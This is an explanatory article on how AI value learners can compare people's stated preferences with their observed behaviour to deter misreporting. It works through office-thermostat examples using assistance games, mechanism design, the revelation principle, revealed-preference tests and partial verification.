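# Checking stated preferences against observed behaviour to deter misreporting

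## What does it mean to check a stated preference against behaviour?

A value learner is an AI system that infers what people want and acts on that basis, such as a heating controller that learns how warm the staff like their office. It can ask people what they prefer and also watch what they do. What a person tells the learner about their own preferences is a *statement*, and the observed behaviour the learner can check it against is the *record*. Checking a stated preference against behaviour means comparing the two and letting the result affect what the learner does, whether it investigates further, or whether the person faces a penalty.

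The learner checks people's stated preferences because they know it will act on what they say and may lie to influence it. Economists call a person's private information their *type*. Here, the type is the person's true preferences, which the learner cannot see directly. A *misreport* is a statement that the person knows is false and makes to influence the decision. Many *mismatches*, or disagreements between statement and record, have other causes, since people also forget, change their minds and settle for what they can afford.

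Whether anyone would bother to misreport depends on whose interests the learner serves.

### One person, one shared goal

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a human and a robot that share a single reward function, a setup now usually called an assistance game. The human knows a parameter θ that determines the reward. The robot starts with only a probability distribution over θ and updates it by watching what the human does. Both receive the same payoff, computed from the true θ. The human has an incentive to teach the robot about θ and no reason to mislead it, because a robot with a less accurate estimate of θ produces less of what the human wants.

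Teaching still differs from acting naturally. In an example from the same paper, the human makes two office items, and then the robot makes either ninety of one kind or fifty of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ. A person with θ = 0.49 slightly prefers staples, and working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that assumes the person is acting as they would alone infers from two staples only that θ is below one half. It guesses 0.25 and makes ninety staples, which are worth 45.9 to the person. If the person makes one of each, the robot makes fifty of each, worth 50. The person therefore gives up 0.02 on their own items to gain 4.1 on the robot's. Making one of each gives a higher total than making two of either kind for every θ between 41/92 and 51/92.

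Nobody has lied here, but the recorded behaviour differs from what the person would have done alone. A learner that overlooks this can make serious mistakes. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, give a block-building example with two possible target shapes. If the robot assumes that the human acts as though alone, and starts out more than two-thirds confident in the wrong shape, no move the human can make will stop it from building that shape. A robot that expects the human to be teaching can identify the goal from a single informative move, at least in the special class of games they study.

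Shared goals don't make the problem easy in general, either. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) proved that, unless the complexity classes RP and NP coincide, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than a fraction 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best joint plan's reward over many rounds. The games are also getting large. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes one with about 10^400 possible reward parameters. But these are difficulties of communication between a person and a learner with the same goal.

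### When misreporting pays

That changes when the learner also serves someone else's interests. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on the 2007 economics award gives an example in which Erika owns a piano that Peter might buy. Each names a price, and if Peter's is higher, they trade halfway between the two. Erika does better by naming a little more than the piano is worth to her, because she loses only the sales that would have gained her almost nothing and gets a better price on the rest. Peter names less than his true value for the same reason. If both valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then even in the best equilibrium (with each price a linear function of the valuation), they trade only when Peter's valuation exceeds Erika's by at least 1/4. This means that seven in sixteen of the sales that would have benefited both never happen. A customer whose shopping assistant passes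 their statements on to the shop has the same reason as Peter to understate what a product is worth to them.

The other case is a decision that several people share, and a small example illustrates most of the theory. A learner sets the temperature of a shared office to the average of three stated ideals, and it accepts any statement from 14 to 26 degrees. Ana's true ideal is 20 degrees, and each of her two colleagues has a true ideal of 23. Each person's loss is the squared distance between the office temperature and their true ideal.

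| | Ana states | Colleagues state | Office | Ana's loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone honest | 20 | 23, 23 | 22 | 4 | 6 |
| Ana misreports | 14 | 23, 23 | 20 | 0 | 18 |

Ana gets exactly the office she wants, and her colleagues are worse off. Nobody can tell from her statement that she misreported her preference, because some people do like a cold room.

Ana's colleagues can exaggerate too. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, point out that under averaging, anyone who finds the result too high or too low can pull it towards their ideal by exaggerating. They have expert panels in mind, but the arithmetic is the same. If both colleagues answer Ana's 14 with 26, the office returns to 22 degrees, and no one can do better by changing their statement. The exaggerations still distort the result. Whether Ana's true ideal were 18 or 21,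 the three statements would be 14, 26 and 26 and the office would be at 22, while honest statements would have averaged 21.3 in the first case and 22.3 in the second. The learner finds out only which side of 22 each person is on.

People do behave like this, at least in the laboratory. In *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, Puppe and Rollmann (2021) had 120 participants, in groups of five, divide a budget among three projects. The experimenters gave each participant an ideal division and paid them more the closer the group's result came to it. Under averaging, participants made extreme proposals when that was clearly their best move, but did so less reliably when the best move was hard to work out. None of the 288 group results under averaging matched what honest proposals would have produced.

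### Rules under which honesty is safe

A *mechanism*, in the sense that the economist Leonid Hurwicz gave the word in 1960, is a rule that assigns an outcome to every collection of messages people might send, and that the designer fixes before they send any. With a record in play the rule has more to cover: it runs from statements and records to decisions, checks and penalties. A mechanism is *incentive compatible* if no one gains by misreporting under it. Write f(t, s) for the outcome when a person states type t and the others state s, and u(x; t) for the value of outcome x to a person whose true type is t. Then the requirement is

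u(f(t, s); t) ≥ u(f(t′, s); t) for every false statement t′.

Economists call a mechanism strategyproof if honesty is each participant's best choice whatever the others state. A weaker condition requires only that honesty be best on average when the others are honest.

The median passes this test, unlike the average. If Ana states 20 and her two colleagues both state 23, the median is 23, and it stays there whatever Ana states. If her colleagues' ideals were 23 and 25, she could move the median only by stating more than 23, which would make the office even warmer. This argument assumes that each person has one ideal point and likes outcomes less the further they are from it. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) recounts Hervé Moulin's 1980 proof that, for such preferences, every strategyproof rule that treats everyone alike takes the median of the n stated ideals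 and n − 1 numbers fixed in advance.

Using the median would make records unnecessary, but it gives a worse decision. At 23 degrees the total loss is 9, all of it Ana's, while the honest average gives a total of 6, the lowest possible at any temperature. The median also doesn't extend well to decisions with several linked parts. Dietrich and List proved that for three or more linked issues, no rule immune to manipulation can accept every consistent set of judgments, always return a consistent result, treat people alike and stay neutral between two opposed camps. In the budget experiment, the median amounts for each project need not add up to the budget. Puppe and Rollmann therefore rescaled them to fit, which made manipulation possible again for some participants, though none of them managed to exploit it. Removing a reason to misreport also doesn't guarantee honesty. Many participants who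 had nothing to gain from a false proposal made one anyway, and only about 14% of the results under this rule were the honest ones.

Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that when people may hold any preferences and chance plays no part, a procedure with three or more possible outcomes either lets one person dictate the result or leaves somebody whose best move depends on what the others do. A voting rule with three or more possible outcomes will therefore sometimes reward a voter for misrepresenting their preferences, unless it is a dictatorship.

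The median avoids this problem only because preferences about temperature are so simple. Most of a value learner's decisions involve more complicated preferences. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train language models on people's comparisons of different outputs. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) showed that existing methods for combining diverse preferences are not strategyproof. In the worst case, a single labeller can make the trained system nearly worthless to the group by overstating a preference about a feature nobody cares about. The paper also used the voting version of Gibbard's result to show that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with k labellers can in the worst case achieve as little as 1/k of the achievable welfare. The paper's own method, which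 is based on a median, does far better if the set of available policies has a convenient shape, but it is then only approximately strategyproof.

### Why asking more cleverly doesn't help

When the learner has no means of verification, several rounds of questions or some kind of bidding can't get more out of people than a plain question. This follows from the *revelation principle*, by which a truthful mechanism can achieve whatever any other mechanism achieves. Gibbard formulated the first version in 1973, and Roger Myerson later developed the general one.

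The office example shows how the proof works. The three colleagues exaggerate until the office settles at 22. A learner could instead ask for their true ideals, work out where the exaggeration would end, and set that temperature directly. With three people and limits of 14 and 26, that temperature is the median of the three stated ideals and the fixed numbers 18 and 22 (the averages when one person or two people, respectively, state 26 and the rest state 14). The median of 18, 20, 22, 23 and 23 is 22, as before, and now nobody gains by lying. The same construction works for any mechanism. If a person could gain by misstating their type in the new version, they could already have gained in the old one by acting as someone of that other type would.

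The principle also limits what a questionnaire can achieve. If some questionnaire always led the office to the honest average, whatever the three ideals were, then a truthful version of it would exist. That version would be averaging, and Ana gains by lying under averaging, so no such questionnaire exists. Charging Ana for her effect on the others could get around this, but Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical for systems of this sort.

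The proof assumes that people of every type can send the same messages, with equal ease and the same consequences. A record of behaviour can make that assumption false, so it offers one more way to avoid the proof's conclusion.

### What a record can do

The learner can also see Ana's home thermostat. Suppose that she keeps it near 20.

A record like this can refute a stated preference only if the link between preference and behaviour has no exceptions. If no one whose ideal is 14 would ever heat their own home to 20, a single evening at 20 disproves Ana's stated ideal of 14, and the learner can decline to count it. Home heating hardly meets this condition, because Ana might prefer 14 and still heat her home to 20 when she has a cold or a parent is visiting.

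More often, the record will only make a statement unlikely. A month of evenings at 20 degrees is possible but improbable for someone who likes 14. To use the month as evidence, the learner needs an estimate of how improbable it is, which takes data on how people with different ideal temperatures heat their homes. Its designer also has to decide how many honest people it may wrongly mark as liars.

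A check can also work because the record is burdensome to fake. Ana could turn her heating down for a month to back up her reported 14, but she would shiver through it. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) found that a burden of this kind can weaken the incentive to mislead when several people teach one robot by demonstration. The check can work even if thermostat settings don't always reflect people's tastes, as long as the faked month is worse for Ana than the colder office is good for her, and an honest person can easily produce a truthful record. If Ana spends her evenings out, she can fake the record without discomfort and even lower her heating bill.

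## Can choices show that a stated preference is false?

Suppose for now that Ana doesn't change her behaviour to fit her story. Even then, we can show that her choices contradict her stated preference only by reasoning about why people choose what they do. Economists have developed this reasoning in their work on *revealed preference*, which means a preference inferred from what a person chose when other options were available.

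### What two choices can contradict

Say Ana spends €100 a month on warm evenings at home and meals out. In January a warm evening costs €5 and a meal costs €10. In February the prices swap.

| Basket | Cost in January | Cost in February |
|---|---|---|
| 4 evenings and 8 meals (bought in January) | €100 | €80 |
| 8 evenings and 4 meals (bought in February) | €80 | €100 |

In January a shopper could have bought the February basket and had €20 left over, but she chose the January basket, so she seems to prefer it. Yet in February she chose the February basket, even though the January one would have left her €20. If her tastes stayed the same and she always wants more of either good in the baskets, no preference fits both choices.

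The *generalised axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP, rules out loops like this one, including longer ones that run through many baskets. Anyone who maximises a stable utility function that rises with quantity will obey it. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved the less obvious converse, that if a set of purchases contains no such loop, some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function explains all of them. In *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) survey later work based on the theorem and note that a computer can run the test as a simple linear program.

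Afriat's theorem guarantees at least one utility function, and there are usually many. *Identifying Cognitive Radars* (Krishnamurthy, Angley and colleagues, 2020) therefore describes the method as returning a set of utility functions. The size of that set matters to a learner checking a statement because, as *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) explains, if the choices don't reveal one basket to be at least as good as another, some preference that fits all the choices ranks the other one higher. Ana's January purchase, considered alone, is inconsistent with a claim that she likes eight evenings and four meals better than what she bought. But two evenings and ten meals would have cost €110, more than she spent, so the purchase is consistent with any rank she gives that basket.

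Loops are also rare. Someone who divided the €100 at random in both months would produce a loop only one time in nine. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, give an example with two goods in which 82% of all possible pairs of choices pass GARP. Adding a third good raises that share to about 95%. They proved that, for a fixed number of choices and under mild conditions on prices, the share that passes approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of goods grows. A loop requires at least one basket that leans heavily towards particular goods, and few ways of spreading money over many goods are that lopsided. So a learner that tracks more kinds of purchase without seeing more choices has a weaker test of consistency.

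Missing purchases are an even bigger problem. *Price Heterogeneity as a Source of Heterogeneous Demand* (2022) points out that if the data leave out purchases of even one good, they can never rule out a consistent preference. Suppose that in February Ana also bought cinema tickets that the learner can't see, and that these would have cost €30 in January. Her full February basket would then have cost €110 in January, more than the €100 she spent, so the contradiction disappears.

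The discussion so far concerns whether *any* preference fits the choices. A stated ideal temperature is a much more specific claim, so choices can contradict it more easily, but whether they do also depends on what the learner assumes about why people heat their homes as they do.

### Taste, price or habit

Without any assumptions, choices cannot show that a stated preference is false. As Dziewulski and colleagues note, a person who is indifferent between all baskets could make any series of purchases. The test therefore has to assume that people want more rather than less.

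Suppose instead that Ana's home thermostat is set to 18 and she truthfully tells the office learner that her ideal is 20. She might keep it at 18 because heating is expensive, but the learner might infer that she likes 18 and is lying. If her discomfort is the squared distance from 20, as before, and each extra degree costs her the equivalent of four units of discomfort, she minimises (T − 20)² + 4T, which is lowest at T = 18. Or the last tenant may have left the dial at 18, and she has never touched it. A period of free heating would help to separate these explanations, because a person who had been saving money would turn the dial up to 20. It would not distinguish a person who likes 18 from one who never touches the dial, since both would leave it at 18.

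More observation doesn't solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into a reward function (what they want) and a planner (how they turn wants into actions). Even an observer who could predict everything the person does couldn't rule out any reward function, because for each one there is some planner that would turn it into exactly those actions. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help, since someone who expertly pursues a goal behaves just like someone who wants the opposite and gets every decision backwards, and the two descriptions are about equally simple. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* explains that because such rival descriptions make the same predictions, no data can change their relative probability. The observer has to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call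 normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want and which mistakes they are likely to make. People constantly make such assumptions about each other and often agree, so inference isn't hopeless. But a learner that accuses Ana of lying because of her thermostat is relying on an assumption that its designers chose, and Ana may reasonably reject it.

### How far honest words and choices drift apart

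One way to judge a mismatch between stated preferences and choices is to find out how common such mismatches are among people who have no reason to lie. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, ran an experiment in which people earned more by describing themselves well. The 267 subjects, all US adults, chose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose for them. One copy of Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5 received only a person's 13 choices, and another received only the prompt. Each copy then predicted what the person would choose in 13 new but similar pairs, and these predictions could determine the person's bonus.

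Claude correctly predicted 74% of the later decisions from the choices and 71% from the prompts, a difference too consistent to be chance. It got 65% right with no information about the person, so the choices added nine points and the prompts six. A standard economic model of attitudes to risk, fitted to the same choices, reached 75%.

Two informative choices were enough to match the prompt. They could come from pairs that were difficult to compare, or from pairs designed to reveal Allais-type patterns, which depart from the standard theory of choice under risk. For example, a person might take a sure prize over a gamble, but switch to the riskier option when the chances of winning each prize shrink by the same factor. Two easy choices raised accuracy only to 68%.

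The prompts seem to have done worse mainly because people struggled to put their preferences into words. When Claude wrote the prompts instead, using each person's 13 choices, accuracy rose to 73%, about the same as using the choices directly. Claude's prompts were also over six times as long as the ones people wrote.

Choices were the better guide for 46% of people and prompts for 28%, and the two tied for 27%. Accuracy fell by 4.1 points for the prompts and 2.6 for the choices with each additional Allais-type pattern a person showed, up to four. Most people also didn't know which source represented them better. When subjects had to pick one of the two agents to decide for them, and one was more accurate, only 56% picked it, which is not clearly better than chance.

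Ellis and Huang judged both agents by later choices, which may have favoured the agent that worked from past choices. Even so, a capable model reading people's prompts got almost four of 13 decisions wrong, although these people had their earlier choices in front of them and money at stake. Poor wording explains only part of that error, because the model also got 26% of decisions wrong when it worked from the past choices.

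When surveys ask people what they would pay, the errors are mostly overstatements. *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) covers 28 studies that used the same method to measure what people said they would pay and what they actually paid. Across 83 comparisons, the median ratio of hypothetical to actual value was 1.35. That is lower than the factor of two or three that many people had assumed, but some of the ratios were far higher. A later analysis of 462 observations from 87 studies, *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, found that people overstate by a factor of two. Some respondents may have exaggerated on purpose, hoping to get the good provided, so these ratios may overstate the honest error.

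Other mismatches arise because people don't always manage to act on what they value. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, give the example of someone who believes that life is priceless but doesn't wear a seatbelt. They also observe that people may report caring more about relationships than income and still take the better-paid job. Such a person can be telling the truth about their values and still lack willpower, need the money for rent, or intend to live differently next year.

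*How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared two years of meat and vegetable purchases by 1,055 supermarket customers in southern China with 22 investment decisions that the same people made in an experiment. How closely a person followed GARP in the shop was unrelated to how closely they followed it in the experiment. Season, time of day and discounts all affected consistency in the shop. The study didn't compare statements with choices, but it suggests that a learner can't infer from someone's shopping how consistent their decisions will be elsewhere.

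How well stated preferences match choices also depends on the wording of the question. Kosfeld, Sharafi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences with Behavioral Experiments and Surveys Across the Globe*, compared survey answers with paid choices made by 1,932 students in China, Colombia, Iran, Kenya and the United States. The choices measured risk-taking, patience, trust, altruism and reciprocity, and the students answered survey questions about each trait in a separate session a week earlier or later. Answers to hypothetical versions of the same tasks predicted the paid choices best. General self-assessments, such as how willing a person is to take risks, did less well and varied more between countries. "What would you set the dial to if heating were free?" should therefore produce fewer mismatches between honest answers and behaviour than "Do you like a warm room?" Specific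 questions don't guarantee a good match, though. Möller and Petzold, in *When Do Factorial Survey Experiments Predict Real Behavior?*, reviewed 16 studies that compared answers about invented situations with observed actions, and found that the results varied widely.

### Which source to believe

Economists have traditionally trusted choices over statements because choices have consequences. Ana can say that she would give half her income to charity without giving up any of it. On this view, a statement is at best a poor substitute for observing what somebody does.

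Abdel Haq and colleagues argue that people's choices aren't necessarily a better guide to their preferences than what they say. For example, economists estimate how much people value a longer life from the extra pay in dangerous jobs. But the people who take such jobs aren't typical, the jobs differ in other ways, and most people are bad at judging small changes in the risk of death. People answering a question calmly may also consider things they overlook when choosing, as with the seatbelt.

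Perhaps neither choices nor statements are the true measure of a preference. In the data of Kosfeld and colleagues, paid choices and their hypothetical versions cluster together statistically, while self-assessments form a separate group. Paid choices better explained differences between countries, while the survey measures better explained differences between individuals, such as who smokes. Kosfeld and colleagues don't think the evidence is enough yet to decide which measure is better. They report that Chapman and colleagues favour paid choices, while Frey and colleagues, who studied attitudes to risk, favour self-assessments.

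AI systems already have to decide whether to follow a person's words or their choices when the two conflict. In the lottery experiment, the agent given the choices and the agent given the prompt disagreed on a quarter of the predictions. When Ellis and Huang gave Claude both sources, it followed the prompt in 67% of these conflicts. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so in 49% of its own set of conflicts. Ellis and Huang suggest that differences in training may explain the gap. If so, developers are influencing whether a person's words or actions count for more, perhaps unintentionally.

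This dispute matters less, however, for detecting misreports. Even if choices were always the better guide to what is good for Ana, a sincere statement that conflicted with them would be a mistake rather than a lie. The learner might have good reason to act on her choices rather than her statement, but no reason to penalise her.

### Looking for the lie itself

If sincerity is what matters, the learner could look for signs of lying instead of comparing statements with behaviour. Stuart Armstrong proposed a similar method in *Using lying to detect human values*, though his aim was to learn what people value. Developers would train an AI to recognise when people lie about facts, which developers can check, and then apply it to what people say about their values. Armstrong argues that people carry a model of their own values, so their values feel like facts to them, and lying about either should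 produce the same hesitations and grimaces. The method needs one normative assumption, that lying about values resembles lying about facts.

Some evidence suggests that the signs of lying in written language differ from one kind of statement to another. *Verbal lie detection using Large Language Models* (Loconte, Russo and colleagues, 2023) compared truthful and invented statements about opinions, memories and plans. Truthful statements about plans used more concrete words than invented ones, but for opinions, which are the closest of the three to values, the false statements used more. In both cases this was the largest difference found, so a detector that had learned from plans to treat concrete language as a sign of truth would misjudge opinions. The study's language model, FLAN-T5, was tiny by present standards, and a stronger model might find subtler cues that apply to both. But it would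 still have to account for the reversal, which comes from how people write.

Signs of lying can be unreliable even when the topic stays the same. In *Automated verbal credibility assessment of intentions*, Kleinberg, van der Toolen and colleagues (2018) correctly classified more than 80% of people as truthful or lying from what they wrote about their weekend plans. Accuracy fell to 63% in a second experiment with new participants.

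A reader's comment on Armstrong's post raises a different objection, that many people who claim values they plainly don't live by aren't lying. They sincerely believe that they are kind or love animals, and they don't notice their own behaviour. A perfect lie detector would accept their account of themselves, which is a problem for Armstrong's original purpose but the right result for a learner meant only to catch misreports.

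### Allowing for honest mismatches

A defender of checking could accept all of this and reply that the learner doesn't need proof. The learner can measure how far honest people's statements usually differ from their records, and question only people whose gap is unusually large.

In a similar problem from engineering, Krishnamurthy and colleagues wanted to tell whether an enemy radar was maximising a utility function when they could observe it only through noisy measurements. An apparent violation of GARP might then be just measurement error. They built a statistical test that limits how often noise leads to a false rejection of utility maximisation, and a method for choosing the signals that make the test most revealing. But engineers can often learn how noisy an instrument is by testing it against a known signal, and there is no equivalent check for Ana's tastes.

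Suppose the learner somehow knows that home temperatures vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and that people's usual home settings differ from their office ideals with a standard deviation of 1.5 degrees because of bills, habits and housemates. Averaging 30 days of readings removes most of the daily variation but none of the lasting differences, so the gap between an honest person's average home temperature and stated office ideal still has a standard deviation of √(2²/30 + 1.5²), or about 1.54 degrees. If the gaps follow a bell curve and the learner wants to question at most 5% of honest people, it has to accept any gap of up to about 3 degrees.

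A calibrated check limits the size of a lie, but people can still gain from smaller lies. In the original example, Ana's home record shows 20, so she can safely state 17 under the check. If her colleagues are honest, this lowers the office temperature from 22 to 21. But if they exaggerate too, and their records show 23, they can safely state 26, and the office ends up at 23, one degree above the honest average. Without the check, the three exaggerations happened to balance at 22. The check makes the result worse here because it halves how far Ana can exaggerate but doesn't restrict her colleagues any further, since the learner never accepted statements above 26.

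The figures would be hard to get. The learner could study people with nothing to gain from lying, but in the survey by Kosfeld and colleagues, the link between answers and paid choices was generally weakest in Kenya, so a tolerance based on students in one country might not suit those in another. The gaps between honest people's answers and their choices don't always follow a bell curve. The overstatements that Murphy and colleagues collected have a long upper tail, so a check that passed nearly all honest people would also have to pass very large exaggerations.

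Even within one population, some honest people will look more suspicious than others. In Ellis and Huang's regression, prompts predicted about 77% of later choices for people with no Allais-type patterns, but only about 61% for people with four. With a single threshold, any penalty would fall mostly on people whose preferences are hard to describe.

The learner may do better with a record that involves fewer honest differences. If Ana sometimes has a meeting room at work to herself and sets the temperature there, neither heating bills nor housemates affect her choice. If that reduced the lasting differences to half a degree, the learner could lower its tolerance from 3 degrees to about 1.2, and Ana alone could shift the office temperature by only 0.4 degrees. But if she knows the learner uses the meeting room to check her statements, she can easily sit in the cold for an hour to support a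 false one.

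## Which lies does partial verification rule out?

Suppose people don't change their behaviour to support a false statement, and the check never makes a mistake. The check may still catch some lies and miss others. If Ana keeps her home at 20 degrees, the learner can refuse a stated ideal of 14 but may have to accept 18. Economists call this *partial verification*, a setting in which each type of person can make some false statements but not others.

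Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, modelled it by giving each type t a set M(t), which contains the statements that a person of that type is able to make. The truth is always among them. Ball and Kattwinkel have since extended the model to tests that people pass only with some probability, but here a statement either gets through or it doesn't. Honesty is then safe if

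u(f(t, s); t) ≥ u(f(t′, s); t) for every t′ in M(t).

This is the earlier requirement for incentive compatibility, except that it ignores lies the person can't tell. More rules satisfy it as the sets M(t) get smaller, and every rule does if each set contains only the truth.

Without verification, the revelation principle guarantees that the learner loses nothing by looking for the best rule only among those that satisfy this inequality. Green and Laffont found that with partial verification, this is guaranteed only under the *nested range condition*, which requires that if t can pass as t′ and t′ can pass as t″, then t can pass as t″. In symbols, if t′ ∈ M(t), then M(t′) ⊆ M(t).

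The principle's proof depends on this condition. Suppose that under some rule, people of type t′ do best by stating t″. The truthful version of the rule gives them the same outcome for stating t′, so anyone who can pass as t′ can now get that outcome too. If the condition holds, all these people could already have stated t″ under the old rule, so the new rule gives them no new options. If it fails, some of them can now get an outcome that the check previously blocked.

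### A rule that relies on a lie

Suppose each member of staff has a private office, and their employer pays €50 a month to anyone who lets the learner lower their heating. Everyone's ideal temperature is 22, 20 or 18 degrees, and everyone wants the money. The learner's goal is to lower the heating only for people whose ideal is 20 or 18, because people whose ideal is 22 would be too cold to work. It has no access to home thermostats, but the thermostat company will confirm a stated ideal if it equals the person's home setting or is two degrees below it. Assume for simplicity that everyone's home setting is their true ideal.

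| True ideal | Can state | Right decision | If the learner lowers it for 20 and 18 | If the learner lowers it for 18 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 22 or 20 | Leave it | States 20, gets it lowered | Can't state 18, so no change |
| 20 | 20 or 18 | Lower it | Gets it lowered | States 18, gets it lowered |
| 18 | 18 | Lower it | Gets it lowered | Gets it lowered |

No truthful rule makes all three decisions correctly. Such a rule would have to lower the heating for anyone who states 20, and then people at 22 would state 20. But lowering it only for those who state 18 gets all three right, because people at 20 will state 18 and people at 22 can't. With equal numbers of each type, the best truthful rule lowers the heating for everyone and gets a third of the decisions wrong. Green and Laffont's own counterexample, retold in *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information* (Strausz,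 2017), has the same structure.

The learner makes the right decisions but can't distinguish people who prefer 20 degrees from people who prefer 18, because both state 18. If it later set the temperature of a shared meeting room by averaging one statement from each type, it would average 22, 18 and 18 and choose 19.3 degrees instead of 20.

A designer who knows that people exaggerate can allow for it, at least roughly, but one who doesn't know may never find out. Feng and Liu (2026), in *Self-Confirming Mechanisms*, study designers who start without knowing how common each type is and learn only from behaviour under their own mechanism. In their equilibrium, the mechanism is optimal given the designer's beliefs, and the beliefs are consistent with what the mechanism reveals. A learner that took the office statements literally could likewise keep believing that nobody's ideal is 20, since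 nobody ever states it.

### Asking for a claim and a proof

Strausz argues that the revelation principle seems to fail here only because Green and Laffont count the decision as the whole outcome. He includes the evidence a person must show as part of the outcome. The learner would then ask people for their ideal, without checking the answer, and tell them what they must prove:

- People who claim 22 keep their heating as it is.
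- People who claim 20 get it lowered if the thermostat company confirms 18 for them.
- People who claim 18 get it lowered on the same condition.

Someone at 20 can now admit it without losing anything. Someone at 22 has no reason to claim 20, because the company won't confirm 18 for them. The learner makes the same decisions as before and can also tell 20 from 18.

The general proof treats evidence a person lacks as evidence they could show only by giving up a prohibitive amount of utility. Every type then has the same options, as the ordinary revelation principle assumes, and types differ only in how much utility they lose by choosing each one. This is true whether or not the nested range condition holds.

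The new arrangement makes honesty safe but doesn't reward it. People at 20 do equally well if they claim 18, so even a slight reason to lie could change their answers. If they expected the learner to use their claims to set the meeting room's temperature, and wanted that room cooler than it would otherwise be, they would claim 18 again.

The arrangement also depends on how far the learner can control which evidence people show. *Principled Mechanism Design with Evidence* (Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz, 2023), which supersedes Strausz's earlier paper, proved that such control can make more outcomes achievable. The control makes no difference if all types agree on which outcome is worst, because the learner can deter people from showing unwanted evidence by giving that outcome to anyone who does. In the private offices, everyone's worst outcome is to keep the heating and not get the €50.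 In a shared office, people may disagree about the worst temperature, and the learner might need something like a fine instead.

### Finding the best rule

Strausz's version restores the principle, but the learner still has to work out which proof to demand for each claim, and that can be very hard. Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2021), in *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification*, proved that when the revelation principle fails in Green and Laffont's sense, finding the best rule is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no algorithm can always find it in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The result holds even if there are two outcomes and everyone prefers the same one, as in the private offices.

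With two outcomes, a rule is a list of the statements that earn the better one. Adding a statement gives that outcome to everyone who can make it, whether or not they are meant to get it, while removing one may exclude people who can't make any other statement on the list. Whether a statement belongs on the list therefore depends on which others are on it. For a heating controller that accepts 13 whole-degree statements, there are only 8,192 possible lists, and a computer can try them all. With 30 possible statements there are over a billion, and a value learner that asks about more than temperature could easily have far more than 30 statements.

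Finding the best truthful rule is much easier if the nested range condition holds and everyone ranks the outcomes in the same order. Zhang and colleagues represent the problem as a network with one chain of links for each type. Each link in a chain stands for an outcome, and its capacity is the cost to the designer of giving that outcome to that type. Cutting a link assigns its outcome to the type. Links of infinite capacity between the chains rule out any set of cuts under which someone could gain from a lie they are able to tell. The cut with the lowest total capacity gives the best truthful rule without randomness, and standard algorithms find it quickly.

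People don't usually rank office temperatures in the same order, though. Zhang and colleagues proved that in this case finding the best truthful deterministic rule is NP-hard, even when the revelation principle holds, there are only three outcomes, and preferences are as simple as those about temperature. If the rule may choose outcomes at random, linear programming solves the problem efficiently, but staff might reasonably object to having their office temperature set at random.

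### Bands, tolerances and one-sided checks

Only some ways of checking statements against a record satisfy the nested range condition. In the shared office example, Ana's ideal is 20 and each of her two colleagues' is 23. Suppose the thermostat company tells the learner whether a person's home setting is in the band 14–18, 18–22 or 22–26, and the learner rejects any statement outside that band. The condition holds because people can pass as anyone in their own band but no one in another, so the check catches exactly the lies that cross a boundary. Ana can still state anything from 18 to 22, so if the learner averages the statements, she will state 18.

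The learner can stop this by counting everyone at the middle of their band, regardless of what they state. That would set the office to (20 + 24 + 24)/3, or about 22.7 degrees. The average of people's true ideals is 22, and the error can't exceed two degrees whatever those ideals are. Nobody can gain by lying, but only because their statements no longer affect the decision.

Suppose instead that the company confirms any statement within two degrees of a person's home setting, without revealing the setting. Ana can still state anything from 18 to 22. The condition fails, though, because a person at 22 can pass as 20 and a person at 20 can pass as 18, but a person at 22 can't pass as 18.

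This tolerance check is useless to a learner that wants honest statements, because any rule that makes honesty safe with the check also makes it safe without one. Fotakis and Zampetakis prove this in general in *Truthfulness Flooded Domains and the Power of Verification for Mechanism Design*, and the office example makes the proof easy to follow. T(18), T(20) and T(22) are the office temperatures that result when Ana states 18, 20 or 22 and her colleagues' statements stay fixed. We assume that nobody in Ana's position gains from a lie of two degrees or less, whatever their ideal temperature.

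1. Suppose that a person at 22 would gain by stating 18 if the check allowed it. They then prefer T(18) to T(22). They like T(22) at least as much as T(20), because stating 20 doesn't help them. So they prefer T(18) to T(20).
2. A person at 18 likes T(18) at least as much as T(20), or they would state 20.
3. A person at 20 is between these two. When people prefer temperatures closer to their ideal, this person must also prefer T(18) to T(20).
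4. But then the person at 20 would gain by stating 18, a lie of only two degrees, which contradicts the assumption.

Repeating the argument rules out gains from larger lies. The check therefore adds nothing to rules such as the median, which are already safe against misreporting, and it can't make averaging safe.

Similar results hold well beyond thermostats. Fotakis and Zampetakis report that Caragiannis, Elkind, Szegedy and Yu had proved one for voting, where the tolerance lets a voter swap two neighbouring candidates in their ranking. The thermostat result would not extend to an office with two rooms at different temperatures, where each person uses the one closer to their ideal, because this case fails a condition that Fotakis and Zampetakis show to be necessary.

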